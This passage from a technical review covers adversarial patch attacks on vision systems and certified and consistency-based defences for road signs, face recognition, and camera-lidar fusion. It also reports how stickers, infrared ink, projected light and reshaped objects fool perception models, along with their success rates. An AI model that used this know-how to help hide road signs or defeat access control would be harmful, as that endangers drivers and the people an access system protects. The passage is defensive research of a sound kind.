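| Plain agreement | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
| HiCert, $\tau$ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| HiCert, $\tau$ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| HiCert, $\tau$ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

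Certified accuracy alone overstates how well HiCert performs. With $\tau$ = 1, it would certify every image but also raise an alarm on every image. Plain agreement does best in the last column. HiCert and PatchGuard++ have the same figure there at the same threshold, but they treat the other images differently. With $\tau$ = 0.8, HiCert raises an alarm on 39.6% of images that PatchGuard++ lets through without any guarantee. That could suit a checkpoint where a guard can take a second look, but a car would be of little use if it raised an alarm on half the signs it read correctly.

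The lack of a certificate matters in practice. When Zhou and colleagues attacked plain agreement, they succeeded on almost all the ImageNet images it couldn't certify. For 94% of images in one ImageNet comparison, HiCert with $\tau$ = 0.8 caught every harmful version that the attack produced, while plain agreement did so for 67.2%.

CrossCert (2024) runs two different recovery defences and compares their predictions. Besides guaranteeing detection, it can guarantee for some images that it won't raise an alarm, which the other detection methods can't do. Its published certified accuracy on ImageNet is 64.8%, slightly below that of plain agreement, and running two defences makes it much slower. Zhou and colleagues didn't rerun it, so it has no comparable false alarm rate.

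### Certificates for images that may already contain a patch

A tester who certifies an image has a clean copy and knows the right answer, but a camera in use provides neither. The system could instead issue a certificate if the model's answer stays the same under every pair of masks. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that this fails when a patch has changed the answer for a certifiable image. The mask that covers the patch brings back the original answer, so the answers disagree and the system can't issue a certificate. PatchCleanser may still return the right answer, but the operator can't tell whether it is safe to rely on.

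MRCert estimates how many patches an image contains. If the answer stays the same under every pair of masks, it treats the image as unpatched. Otherwise it looks for one mask that gives an answer no two further masks can change, and returns that answer because the mask has probably removed the only patch. It certifies such an image only if some mask gives an answer that stays the same under any three further masks. The certificate guarantees that adding or changing one patch anywhere wouldn't alter the result. Since the clean image differs from the captured one by a single patch, the result must be the same for both.

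In one test, an adversarial patch covered 0.5% of each of 500 ImageNet images. Among the images where the patch changed the model's answer, MRCert gave the right answer with a certificate for 35.1%. PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, did so for none. With a 2% patch, MRCert's rate was 24.8% and PatchCURE's was again zero.

MRCert always returns an answer, so it has no false alarm rate. But an operator who trusted only certified answers would reject many ordinary images. Against a 2% patch, 39.5% of clean ImageNet images got a correct answer with a certificate, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE. Certifying 50,000 images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each. The certificate proves only that the answer matches the one for the clean image, which the model may have misread.

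### Certifying road signs

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser hardly worked on road signs, even though these look like an easy case, with few classes and standard designs. They used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 classes, and allowed one square patch of up to 2.4% of the image. With a normally trained ResNet-50, a common recognition network, the defence certified only 4.8% of the test images, although the network was 99.2% accurate without it.

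Signs are difficult to certify because their meaning often depends on a small symbol in the middle. A dog with a mask over its head is still recognisable from its body, but speed-limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once the digits are hidden. With a smaller network, masks at the border caused errors in about 3% of images, while the four masks over the centre caused errors in 50% to 59%. One wrong answer among the 666 loses the certificate. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test could be certified with the smaller network.

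Saxena and colleagues changed only the training. They covered every training image with two masks from the defence's own set, and half the time one of the two came from the central part of the grid. On a 128-pixel image each mask is 38 pixels wide, so parts of the digits often remain visible and the network can learn to read them. The proof applies to any recognition model, so it still holds after the new training.

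| ResNet-50 on 2,000 test signs | Normal training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signs read correctly, no defence | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Ordinary signs read correctly, with PatchCleanser | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Certified accuracy | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Patched signs read correctly, no defence | 76.6% | 80.7% |
| Patched signs read correctly, with PatchCleanser | 74.6% | 85.7% |

With a normally trained network, PatchCleanser made results under attack slightly worse, because the network misclassified too many masked signs. Training the network with masks raised certified accuracy to 60.0% and accuracy under attack to 85.7%.

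The 85.7% comes from digital patches designed against the network without its defence and placed at random positions. An attacker who knew about PatchCleanser could probably lower accuracy further, but not below 60.0% on these images with a patch of the allowed size. But the complete system also misread 6.3% of ordinary signs, or about one in 16, compared with 0.8% for the normal network without a defence. The team trained each network only once, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

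Zhou and colleagues also tested detection on the German signs, and their results support the idea that training on incomplete pictures helps. Against a patch covering 0.5% of the image, plain agreement certified 42.8% of the signs with a ResNet and 82.2% with a masked autoencoder, which first learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. The networks also differ in other ways, so this training may not explain the whole gap.

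### Assumptions behind the proof

The developer has to choose the largest patch the defence should withstand. If the attacker uses a bigger one, the masks may not cover it, and the guarantee no longer applies. A higher limit is safer but lowers certified accuracy. On a 60-centimetre sign that fills the picture, the 2.4% limit in the traffic-sign test corresponds to a sticker about 9 centimetres wide. *CertMask* leaves unknown patch sizes to future work.

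A guarantee also depends on the number and shape of the patches. Eykholt and colleagues fooled their classifiers with several stickers on one stop sign, so a certificate against a single patch would not have covered their attack. PatchCleanser can allow for two patches by using two masks, but certification must then check combinations of up to four masks, and 36 mask positions give 66,711 combinations. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches that each covered 1% of the image and 63.2% against one patch that covered 2%. Allowing any rectangle that covers 1%, instead of only a square, reduced certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%.

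Byrd Victorica and colleagues describe two other attempts to relax these assumptions. ViP, a certified defence for one family of recognition models, uses masks with two separate openings to cover two patches of known size. Object Seeker, which protects models that locate objects, splits the image along horizontal and vertical lines, so the defender doesn't need to know the patch's size. Its version for two patches does require the size to be known, and it takes a lot of computation.

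Adversarial glasses are a difficult shape for such masks because they cover little of the face but stretch across both eyes. A square mask large enough to hide them would also hide much of the face, and a wide rectangular one would still hide the eye area. The certified defences described here were tested on general photos and road signs, so their certified accuracy on faces is unknown.

The proof also requires every pixel outside the patch to stay the same. Make-up across the whole face, a coloured light on a sign and a sticker on the camera lens can all break this condition, and patterned clothes can exceed any practical limit on patch size. Even a small sticker may cast a shadow or reflect light onto its surroundings. A certificate also covers only one photo of a sign, so an approaching car would need a new certificate for every frame.

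These methods also run the recognition model dozens or hundreds of times for each image, so they are not independent of it.

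## What takes the place of a liveness check for a road sign?

In place of a liveness check, a car can use what researchers call a consistency check. Its software tests whether the recognition model's answer fits with information that a door camera lacks: many images of the same sign from different distances, the car's speed, and sometimes a map of the road. Proving that the sign is genuine would help little, because a stop sign with stickers on it is still a real stop sign, just as a living person in adversarial glasses can still pass a liveness check.

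The usefulness of such a check depends on whether the attacker hides a sign, alters it so that the model classifies it as a different one, or makes the model detect a sign that isn't there.

### Labels that change during the approach

The simplest check compares the model's labels for the same sign over time. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) describes HUDSON, a system that gives a language model several successive frames of driving data. In one case study, the first three frames contained a stop sign and the car began to brake. From the fourth frame on, an attacker changed the label to a speed limit. HUDSON flagged the contradiction and slowed the car for a possible stop sign.

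A sticker is harder to catch by comparing frames because it is already on the sign when the car arrives, so there may be no correctly labelled frames to compare with. When Eykholt and colleagues tested their stickers, the classifier gave the attackers' chosen label to all but about one in seven of the drive-by frames, and to every image taken from a fixed position. A check for inconsistent labels could therefore have detected the attack in the drive-by frames but not in the fixed-position images.

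The car's movement generally helps the defender, because a printed pattern can't change with the viewpoint. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, rebuilt real scenes as 3D models, placed patches in them and rendered them from many positions. Patches that worked from the view they were designed for often failed outside a narrow range of distances and angles. A car with several cameras can also compare views taken at the same moment. The detector in *AD$^2$* (2026) uses both successive frames and the overlapping views of three cameras, and learns from examples what consistent images look like.

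### Cars that remember signs

Some cars on sale already combine frames in a simple way. In their study of commercial cars, Wang and colleagues list the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson as candidates. They tested four of these five models, labelled C1 to C4, but agreed with the manufacturers not to disclose which. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both.

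The team drove each car at 5 mph across a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, past signs carrying patterns from three earlier studies. They tested each combination of car, sign and pattern three times, and the pattern hid the sign in either all three runs or none. Only two combinations worked, both hiding the stop sign from C2. One attack failed on every car, although it had fooled unfamiliar models 89.8% of the time in its original study. Three failed runs are weak evidence about a single combination, since the true success rate could still be as high as 63% (the 95% upper bound), but failure in 28 of 30 combinations is much better evidence that these patterns rarely work on commercial cars.

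To test the cars' memory, the team parked each car, displayed an ordinary sign for one or three seconds, and hid it for 20 to 60 seconds. They then drove past the spot where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 remembered the sign in every trial, while C1 never did. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for at most about three seconds.

Wang and colleagues explain this memory by what drivers need, since a stop sign matters until the car has passed it and a new speed limit applies only after the sign. They do not describe the memory as a security feature. It also cannot be the only reason the attacks failed, because C1 has no such memory and still resisted all of them.

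Memory nevertheless changes an attacker's chances. Suppose the approach consists of $m$ stretches of road, each long enough for the car to detect a sign and store it, and an attack succeeds in each stretch with probability $x$. Hiding a sign requires success in every stretch, while a false sign has to appear in only one:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-x)^m$$

With $x = 0.5$ and five stretches, the hiding attack succeeds 3.1% of the time and the appearing attack 96.9%.

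Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to printed attacks that they filmed outdoors against research models. The hiding attack by Eykholt and colleagues succeeded in 56.8% of frames on average when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. It worked in nearly every frame from more than 20 metres away but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its estimated success rate against a car with memory was 6.6%. Another method can hide signs or create false ones, and its estimated success rates against unfamiliar models were 12.4% for hiding signs and 64.2% for creating false ones. The team calculated these estimates and did not test false signs on the four cars.

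The formulas treat the stretches as independent, but the same printed pattern appears in all of them, so it will tend to succeed in all or fail in all. Hiding a sign is therefore easier than the first formula suggests, and making a false one appear is harder than the second suggests. The real gap in difficulty between the two attacks is probably smaller.

The distance at which an altered sign must fool the car depends on whether the car keeps its first reading or replaces it with later ones. If it keeps the first, the attack has to work only from far away. If a later speed limit replaces an earlier one, the attack has to work over the last stretch before the sign. Wang and colleagues did not test which rule the cars follow. However, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed, altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled commercial systems in real driving.

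### An alarm after k of n frames

A consistency check can combine evidence from several frames. Suppose the software measures a sign's outline in each of $n$ frames and compares it with the shape expected from the model's label. The shapes differ if, for instance, the model reads an octagonal sign as a speed limit. The system raises an alarm only if the shapes differ in at least $k$ of the $n$ frames.

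If each frame disagrees with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of an alarm is

$$P(\text{alarm}) = \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

In the invented example below, the system uses ten frames. Because of blur and measurement errors, 5% of the frames of ordinary signs disagree, while 60% of the frames of attacked signs do.

| Disagreeing frames needed for an alarm | Ordinary signs that cause an alarm | Attacked signs that cause no alarm |
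|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 40.1% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 10 | 8.6% | 0.2% |
| 3 of 10 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.006% | 16.6% |

Raising an alarm after a single frame would make the check useless, because it would go off at two in five ordinary signs. Requiring three frames makes both false alarms and missed attacks rare. Requiring five almost eliminates false alarms but misses one attack in six.

These figures are too optimistic because the frames of one approach are not independent, since they show the same sign in the same light through the same camera. If a branch covers part of an ordinary sign in one frame, it probably does so in the next. In the extreme case, 5% of ordinary signs disagree in all ten frames and the other 95% in none. The rate per frame is still 5%, but 5% of ordinary signs cause a false alarm whatever the value of $k$. If 60% of attacked signs disagree in every frame and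 the rest in none, the check misses 40% of attacks. Real approaches lie somewhere between this case and full independence.

The choice of frames matters. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records ten in a third of a second. A car at 50 km/h moves less than five metres in that time, so the frames are nearly identical. Ten frames spread over the approach from 50 metres to 10 metres provide more varied evidence, but the alarm comes later and leaves less time to brake.

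### Objects that move like their labels

A label can also conflict with the way an object moves. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, used this in a check called PercepGuard. If an attacker mounts a monitor on the back of a car so that the model labels the car a person, the "person" still travels at the speed of traffic. PercepGuard works as follows:

1. The car's ordinary software draws a box around each object, labels it, and tracks the box from frame to frame.
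2. PercepGuard records the position, height and width of the box in each frame.
3. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary forward, predicts what kind of object the boxes belong to.
4. Once it has enough frames, the system raises an alarm if this prediction differs from the label.

The check doesn't use the pixels, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker used a sticker, a monitor or a projector. On real driving videos of five kinds of road user, it raised false alarms for 5% of objects. Man and colleagues found that about five frames were enough for a decision, which they said would take 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But the test videos had only five frames a second, so five frames covered about a second of movement. The boxes change much less in 0.17 seconds, so the check may do worse.

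All the main digital attacks tried to get a car labelled as a person. Against attackers unaware of the check, PercepGuard detected at least 99.6% of successful attacks. Against attackers who had a copy of it, the rate fell to 85.7% for the largest patch, which was big enough to cover the back of most cars in the videos. These attackers changed the label and also made the box tall and narrow, like a person's.

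Man and colleagues then added the car's own speed and the object's relative speed to the network's input. A tall, narrow box that keeps pace with a car at motorway speed is unlikely to be a person. In a driving simulator, this version detected 99.4% of adaptive attacks with the same patch size, though the earlier 85.7% isn't directly comparable because it came from real videos. Detection fell to 85.3% when the attacker could also falsify the speed sensor, and to 72.7% when she could falsify the lidar (a laser distance sensor) as well. In physical tests with a monitor or projector on a moving vehicle, the check detected 43 of 45 attacks.

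Later tests by other teams were less favourable:

- *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested PercepGuard on 147 sequences in which a model mistook cars for pedestrians. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.781.
- In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), the attack shifted the boxes slightly and left the labels alone. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 scenes. It looks for wrong labels, so this is a limit of its purpose more than a failure.
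- *FlyTrap* (2025) presents an attack on camera systems that follow a moving target. A version designed to keep the boxes consistent reduced PercepGuard's detection rate to 2.8%, below its usual rate of false alarms.

PercepGuard's simulated data included road signs as one class, but none of the main attacks targeted them. A stop sign and a speed-limit sign both stand still beside the road, so their bounding boxes move in much the same way and the check can't distinguish them. It could be more useful against a false sign on something that moves, such as a picture of a stop sign on the back of a van.

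A sign's box also contains information about its size. An object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ is $w = fW/Z$ pixels wide in the image, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the box grows from $w_1$ to $w_2$ while the car travels a distance $d$ towards a stationary object, the remaining distance is

$$Z_2 = \frac{d\,w_1}{w_2-w_1}$$

Suppose $f$ is 1,000 and the box grows from 15 to 25 pixels over 20 metres of driving. By then the sign is $20\times15/10 = 30$ metres away, and its width is $25\times30/1{,}000 = 0.75$ metres, about right for an American stop sign. The estimated width of a small printed copy would be too small for a real sign. The picture on the van would not grow if the van stayed at the same distance. But if the first box measured 16 pixels instead of 15, the estimated width would rise to 0.89 metres, so the software would need to average many frames.

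Movement can also expose false objects in lidar data. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) reports that a check on predicted movement detected 98% of fake cars. The paper leaves smaller objects to future work.

### Several cues at once

Imitating several cues may be much harder for an attacker than imitating one. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines an object's three-dimensional size, surface texture, behaviour and interactions with other road users. For example, a car that the model mislabels as a person still has the size and metallic surface of a car, and the driver behind it still keeps a following distance.

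PhySense first estimates a three-dimensional box for each object from the camera image. It then represents the scene as a graph, in which objects are points and interactions are the lines between them. It looks for the labels that together best fit all the cues, giving more weight to the cues that are most informative for each kind of object. If a label differs from the recognition model's, PhySense treats the mismatch as an attack and suggests its own label. To save time, it keeps an object's label if the two agreed in earlier frames.

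PhySense detected 99.65% to 100% of wrong labels across two collections of real driving videos and one from a simulator, and suggested the right label in at least 98% of cases. False alarms ranged from 0% on one collection to 5.2% on another. The average delay was 0.037 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about half a metre. For one collection, the paper also reports a false negative rate above 5%, which is hard to reconcile with those detection rates.

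When Yu and colleagues ran PercepGuard on the same attacks, it detected 95.9% of them but had a false alarm rate of 23.3%, compared with 5% in its developers' own test. It often mistook pedestrians and cyclists for vehicles, partly because the tracker lost them for a few frames, after which they seemed to jump forward. Jujutsu, the patch defence that tests a suspicious region on other pictures, missed 79.8% of the attacks because a pattern designed for one vehicle often had a different effect in those pictures.

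Size was the most important cue. Removing it reduced the share of correct suggestions from 98.3% to 70.2%, while removing any one other cue reduced it to between 83% and 89%. This somewhat supports measuring a sign's size.

Yu and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks. Of the patterns that targeted the texture and behaviour cues, 12% got past PhySense in at least one video. The rate was 7% for patterns optimised against the final output, and attempts to exploit the labels kept from earlier frames never succeeded. Parts of PhySense use fixed rules that prevent the most efficient search, so the attacker had to use a slower one. Yu and colleagues accept that an attacker with more time and computing power could do better.

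The tests covered bicycles, buses, pedestrians, cars and trucks, but no signs. Two of the cues would probably help little with an altered sign, because a stop sign and a speed-limit sign are both painted metal and neither moves. Interactions might help more, because if the cars ahead all stop at an empty junction, there may well be a stop sign the model has missed or misread.

### Shape, maps and depth

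Road signs have an advantage over cars and people because official rules fix their appearance. Man and colleagues describe an earlier system by Gürel and colleagues that checks whether a sign's colour, text and shape match its label. A stop sign, for instance, has to be an octagon. The stickers used by Eykholt and colleagues left the sign's outline intact, so the shape check would have contradicted the model's answer of "45 mph speed limit". Checking shape and colour can't help when an attacker makes the model read a 30 sign as 80, because the two signs share both. The software also has to measure the shape reliably, and if it uses a neural network to do so, an attacker may be able to fool that network too.

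The system can check a sign reading against a map. If the map gives a limit of 30 and the model reads 80, the system can keep the lower limit or alert the driver. A map can also reveal a stop sign that the camera never detects, because the entry doesn't depend on the image. But maps go out of date and may not include temporary signs at roadworks. A position error of a few metres can also place the car on a parallel road with a different limit. A system that treated every conflict as an attack would therefore reject many ordinary signs.

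Few cars seem to make this comparison. Wang and colleagues checked the official websites and manuals of the 13 leading brands in the United States that offer sign recognition, and those of 12 brands mentioned only cameras. Maps can't be the reason the attacks on the four cars failed, because the team had put the signs up temporarily on a roof.

Lidar and radar measure the distance to a surface, not the picture on it. Lidar could expose a sign that an attacker projects onto a wall, because there is no separate plate there. It may also pick up a plate on a post where the model has detected nothing, though this could be an advertisement or the back of another sign. Radar has lower resolution and would probably struggle with small signs. A second sensor also makes its own mistakes. When Yu and colleagues based PhySense on lidar boxes, its accuracy was only 85.6%, because the lidar software sometimes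 missed objects even without an attack. An attacker may also design one object to fool both sensors.

The table shows which checks could detect each kind of attack on a sign.

| Attack | Labels over time | Movement and size | Shape and colour rules | Map | Lidar depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sign | Yes, if the model detects the sign in some frames | No, because there is no box to track | Only if separate software searches for sign shapes | Yes, if the map includes the sign | Partly: it may find a plate but can't read it |
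| Altered sign | Yes, if the label changes | No | Yes, if the false label requires a different shape or colour | Yes, if the map is up to date | No |
| Sign that is not there | Yes, if it appears only briefly | Yes, if it moves or has the wrong size | Only if it doesn't look like a real sign | Yes, but new and temporary signs look the same to the check | Yes for a projection, no for a printed sign on a post |

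A temporary 30 sign that the model reads as 80 in every frame would pass all of these checks, because its shape, size and movement fit either limit and the map has no entry for it.

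## Does it help if the check does not depend on the recognition model?

A sticker that makes a car read a 30 speed limit sign as 80 has no effect on the car's map. A check that uses the map can therefore be right when the recognition model is wrong, which is the main argument for a check that doesn't depend on the model. But independence is a matter of degree, and a check with its own software, training data and even sensor can still fail on the same objects as the model.

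### Degrees of independence

The table sorts checks by what they have that the recognition model lacks.

| What the check has of its own | Example | What it may still share with the recognition model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | SentiNet and TaintRadar, which run the recognition model on altered copies of the image | The model itself |
| Weights, the numbers a network learns in training | A second copy of the same network, trained again | Design, task and often training data |
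| Training data and task | NAPGuard, which learns to find patches, or a network that judges liveness from one colour image | The camera image and the general weaknesses of neural networks |
| Principle | A fixed limit on entropy, or on the size of a sign | The camera image |
| Sensor | A depth camera, near-infrared camera or lidar | A neural network that interprets the data |

The order is only rough, because a check can be independent in one respect and not in another. A depth camera is a separate sensor, but if a neural network interprets its data, an attacker may be able to mislead that network in much the same way as the recognition model. A fixed limit on a sign's size relies on the same camera as the recognition model, but nothing in it is learned except perhaps the software that finds the sign's edges.

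### The chance of passing both

An attacker at a door has to get past both the check and the recognition model. Her chance of doing so is

$$P(\text{passes both}) = P(\text{passes the model})\times P(\text{passes the check}\mid\text{passes the model})$$

The last term is the chance that an object passes the check, given that it fools the model. Suppose 10% of adversarial accessories fool the model and 10% pass the check. If the two results are independent, 1% do both, but if 80% of those that fool the model also pass the check, 8% do both.

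| Out of 1,000 accessories | Independent | Strongly related |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the model and pass the check | 10 | 80 |
| Fool the model only | 90 | 20 |
| Pass the check only | 90 | 20 |
| Neither | 810 | 880 |

Testing the check alone would give a 10% error rate in both cases. But an attacker who can try 20 accessories picked at random has an 18% chance of at least one success in the independent case and an 81% chance in the other.

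Few published tests include the conditional figure. It was about 70% for the 3D-printed face pieces that Yang and colleagues tried on one commercial device.

Even a check that is completely independent of the recognition model doesn't stop an attacker who knows about the check, because she can search for one of the ten in the first row.

### Transfer between models

A second network is a good check on the first only if it makes different mistakes, and an object designed to fool one network often fools others. Researchers call this transfer. A common explanation is that networks trained for the same task on similar pictures rely on similar features. Carlini and Wagner found with their two copies of a detector that separate training data is not enough to prevent transfer.

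Networks with less in common share fewer mistakes. In *Accessorize in the Dark*, Cohen and Sharif (2023) designed glasses to fool face recognition in near-infrared light and tested them on models other than the one they were designed against. Three of the models are closely related. LightCNN-DVG is a further-trained version of LightCNN, and LightCNN-Rob is LightCNN-DVG with adversarial training. The fourth, ResNeSt, has a different design. The table shows how often the wearer dodged recognition.

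| Glasses designed against | Tested on | Digital glasses | Printed glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightCNN | LightCNN-DVG | 100% | 43.33% |
| LightCNN-DVG | LightCNN-Rob | 76.95% | 63.33% |
| LightCNN-DVG | ResNeSt | 38.67% | 0% |
| ResNeSt | LightCNN-DVG | 1.32% | 0% |
| ResNeSt | LightCNN-Rob | 20.04% | 33.33% |

The printed figures come from three wearers with ten images each, so the 33.33% in the last row could come entirely from one wearer's ten images.

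Impersonation transferred much less, because the second model has to mistake the wearer for the same person as the first did. Between ResNeSt and the LightCNN models, it succeeded in at most 0.39% of digital attempts and never with printed glasses. A door that opened only when two unrelated models identified the same employee would have stopped almost all of these attacks, though an attacker who knew about both could design glasses against them.

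Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, ran the same digital attack on three collections of faces and found a similar pattern. Dodging attacks transferred between LightCNN and LightCNN-DVG 82% to 97% of the time, while glasses designed against ResNeSt fooled the other models 0% to 29% of the time.

Attacks also transfer less reliably to products whose details are secret. In their survey of attacks on face recognition, Wang and colleagues list strong transfer to commercial and confidential systems as still difficult for attackers.

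A check trained for a different task may be more independent of the recognition model than one that differs only in its weights. In the AdvFAS tests, an ordinary anti-spoofing network caught most objects designed to fool a face recognition model. It caught few of those designed to fool anti-spoofing, so the benefit disappears once the attacker takes the check into account.

### Rules with no learned part

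No pattern can fool a fixed rule the way it can fool a neural network, but an attacker who knows the rule can design an object that satisfies it. Whether that object can still fool the recognition model depends on the rule.

An attacker can easily get around a limit on entropy, because a plain black sticker passes it. A rule that American speed-limit signs must be rectangular makes it harder to pass off a stop sign as one, because the attacker would have to cover or replace the whole sign.

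Attackers can also pass checks based on physical measurements. A rule that a face must have depth stops a flat photo, but a living attacker satisfies it with her own face. Separate liveness services can also fail against objects shaped to fit a face. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) reports that patches designed with a 3D simulation of the face passed a commercial liveness service more consistently than patches designed without one.

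A second sensor can still add information that the colour image lacks, which is why Tramèr's theorem doesn't count against it.

### Near-infrared cameras

Phones and access-control systems use near-infrared face recognition, which works in the dark. Cohen and Sharif thought it might resist adversarial glasses better than ordinary face recognition, because infrared images vary less with lighting and have one channel instead of three.

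Their results did not support this. In a dark room, three people faced an infrared camera wearing printed glasses that covered 8% of the image. The team designed the glasses with full knowledge of each of six models. Dodging succeeded in 98.33% of images on average and impersonation in 77.77%. The adversarially trained model was the hardest to fool, but dodging still worked in 96.66% of images and impersonation in 36.66%. Against that model, one wearer passed as the victim in all ten images, another in one and the third in none. With so few wearers and a single room, the impersonation rates could be quite different for other people.

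In the 2025 follow-up, Xie and colleagues used a transparent ink that is hard for people to see but absorbs near-infrared light, so it looks dark to the infrared camera. They chose the ink's shape and position using only the model's answers and confidence scores. They filmed about 350 frames while the wearer's head turned and tilted, and compared the ink with glasses designed by Cohen and Sharif's method and with randomly placed ink.

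| Model | Designed ink | Glasses | Ink in random places |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeSt | 95.42% | 100% | 90.91% |
| LightCNN | 83.49% | 55.44% | 28.86% |
| LightCNN-DVG | 80.05% | 22.54% | 13.89% |
| LightCNN-Rob | 70.82% | 78.74% | 50.28% |

The designed ink succeeded in 82.46% of frames on average and the glasses in 64.18%. Random ink, shown in the last column, fooled ResNeSt almost as often as designed ink did. That model probably fails whenever something darkens part of the face, so its high rates are weak evidence of the attack's quality. The LightCNN-DVG results are better evidence, since designing the ink raised the success rate from 13.89% to 80.05%.

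Both teams attacked recognition models that use infrared images, but neither tested whether one object could fool a colour recognition model and an infrared check together. The ink barely changes the colour image, so a system that ran recognition on both colour and infrared images might detect that the two results differ. Xie and colleagues also say that attacks on ordinary face recognition transfer poorly to infrared systems.

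Attackers can try to fool both the recognition model and the check. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a review that covers paired visible and thermal cameras, explains that a pattern must either transfer from one camera to the other or use something that affects the thermal image, such as a heating element. Some newer attacks target both images from the start, including one in *MEC-Patch* (2026) based on how well different materials emit heat.

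### Structured light

In *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) interfered with the pattern that a structured-light system projects onto a face, so the system recorded false distances. One version altered the pattern from the system's own projector, and the other added light from a second projector.

The team built its own test system from an industrial camera and home projectors, about 1.5 metres from the face. In tests with ten people, both versions succeeded in 90% of dodging attempts and 40% of impersonation attempts. If the 40% means four people out of ten, it is compatible with a true rate of about 17% to 69%. The attacks targeted recognition models that work on 3D data, and the team did not test a commercial phone or its liveness check.

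In simulation, attacks designed against one 3D model dodged recognition by another in 17% to 54% of cases. The same attack can therefore also fool different models that use depth, though these rates are lower than those between the closely related LightCNN models.

This attack falsifies the measured distances before any recognition model uses them. Wei and colleagues likewise describe it as corrupting the acquisition of the 3D data. Replacing the neural network with a fixed rule wouldn't necessarily help, because the rule would receive the same false distances. But the attacker needs either control of the built-in projector, which Li and colleagues say she usually doesn't have, or a second projector aimed at her face. A second projector is much more equipment than a pair of glasses, and a guard would be more likely to notice it.

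### One object against a camera and a lidar

Many self-driving cars combine a camera with lidar, on the assumption that an attacker can't fool both at once. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption by designing objects that neither sensor's software would detect. They altered the objects' shape, which affects both the camera image and the lidar data. A sticker wouldn't have worked because it changes how an object looks but barely changes its shape.

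The team made digital versions of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car, and placed each in 100 recorded driving scenes. The detection models came from Baidu Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, and the team knew the models' internals. An attack counted as successful only if both the camera model and the lidar model missed the object. The altered cones and benches succeeded in every scene, and the toy cars in 91% to 97%. Random changes of about the same size to the cone's shape succeeded in only 8%.

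The physical tests were more limited:

- A lidar on a real car detected an ordinary 75-centimetre cube in 84 of 99 frames and an altered, 3D-printed one in only 1 of 108. The team lost access to the car before it could test the camera as well.
- In a miniature road scene, a normal cone at about one-seventh scale was detected by at least one sensor in 19 of 20 positions. An altered cone escaped both sensors in 18 of 20.

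In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the normal cone every time. Objects designed against one pair of models also fooled other pairs about 75% of the time, although some pairs shared a model.

The camera and lidar were separate sensors, but each relied on a neural network to interpret its data. The lidar could still measure a solid object in the road, but its network failed to recognise the object. A simple rule that treats any tall group of lidar points in the lane as an obstacle might have stopped the car, but Cao and colleagues did not test one. Such a rule would probably make the car brake for harmless things such as exhaust fumes or a drifting plastic bag.

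### A higher cost or another target?

People who favour physical measurements argue that these make attacks harder, while further training does not. Cao and colleagues' results partly support this. Once lidar was involved, stickers no longer worked and random shapes rarely did. The team could afford only a miniature cone for its test, because printing a one-metre cone requires an industrial 3D printer. After the camera model was retrained on attacked images, the attack still succeeded 69% of the time. After a quick form of adversarial training, it succeeded 95% of the time. Both attacks used the same kind of object.

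Other evidence supports this. In *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) found that attacks on cameras often work without knowledge of the system, whereas attacks on lidar and radar tend to assume full knowledge. Yang and colleagues note that most earlier physical attacks on face recognition were either easy to detect or ineffective against commercial systems, which is why they turned to 3D-printed pieces. But none of these studies measured how much money or time an attack takes, and an object that is expensive to design may be cheap to copy.

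The opposing view is that every sensor gives the attacker another target. The near-infrared and structured-light attacks support this, since both succeeded against the kind of sensor a defender might add. Khan and colleagues add that software for combining sensor data also becomes a target. They cite one attack that uses objects to interfere with camera, lidar and radar at once, and another that keeps the false camera and lidar data consistent. Sixteen of the 48 studies propose combining sensors as a defence, often without evidence that it would stop the attack in question.

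How much each argument matters depends partly on how the system combines its sensors. Suppose an attacker can fool the camera and the lidar 20% of the time each, independently.

| Rule for reporting an object | Chance of hiding a real object | Chance of creating a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Report it if either sensor detects it | 4% (she must fool both) | 36% (she must fool at least one) |
| Report it only if both sensors detect it | 36% (she must fool at least one) | 4% (she must fool both) |

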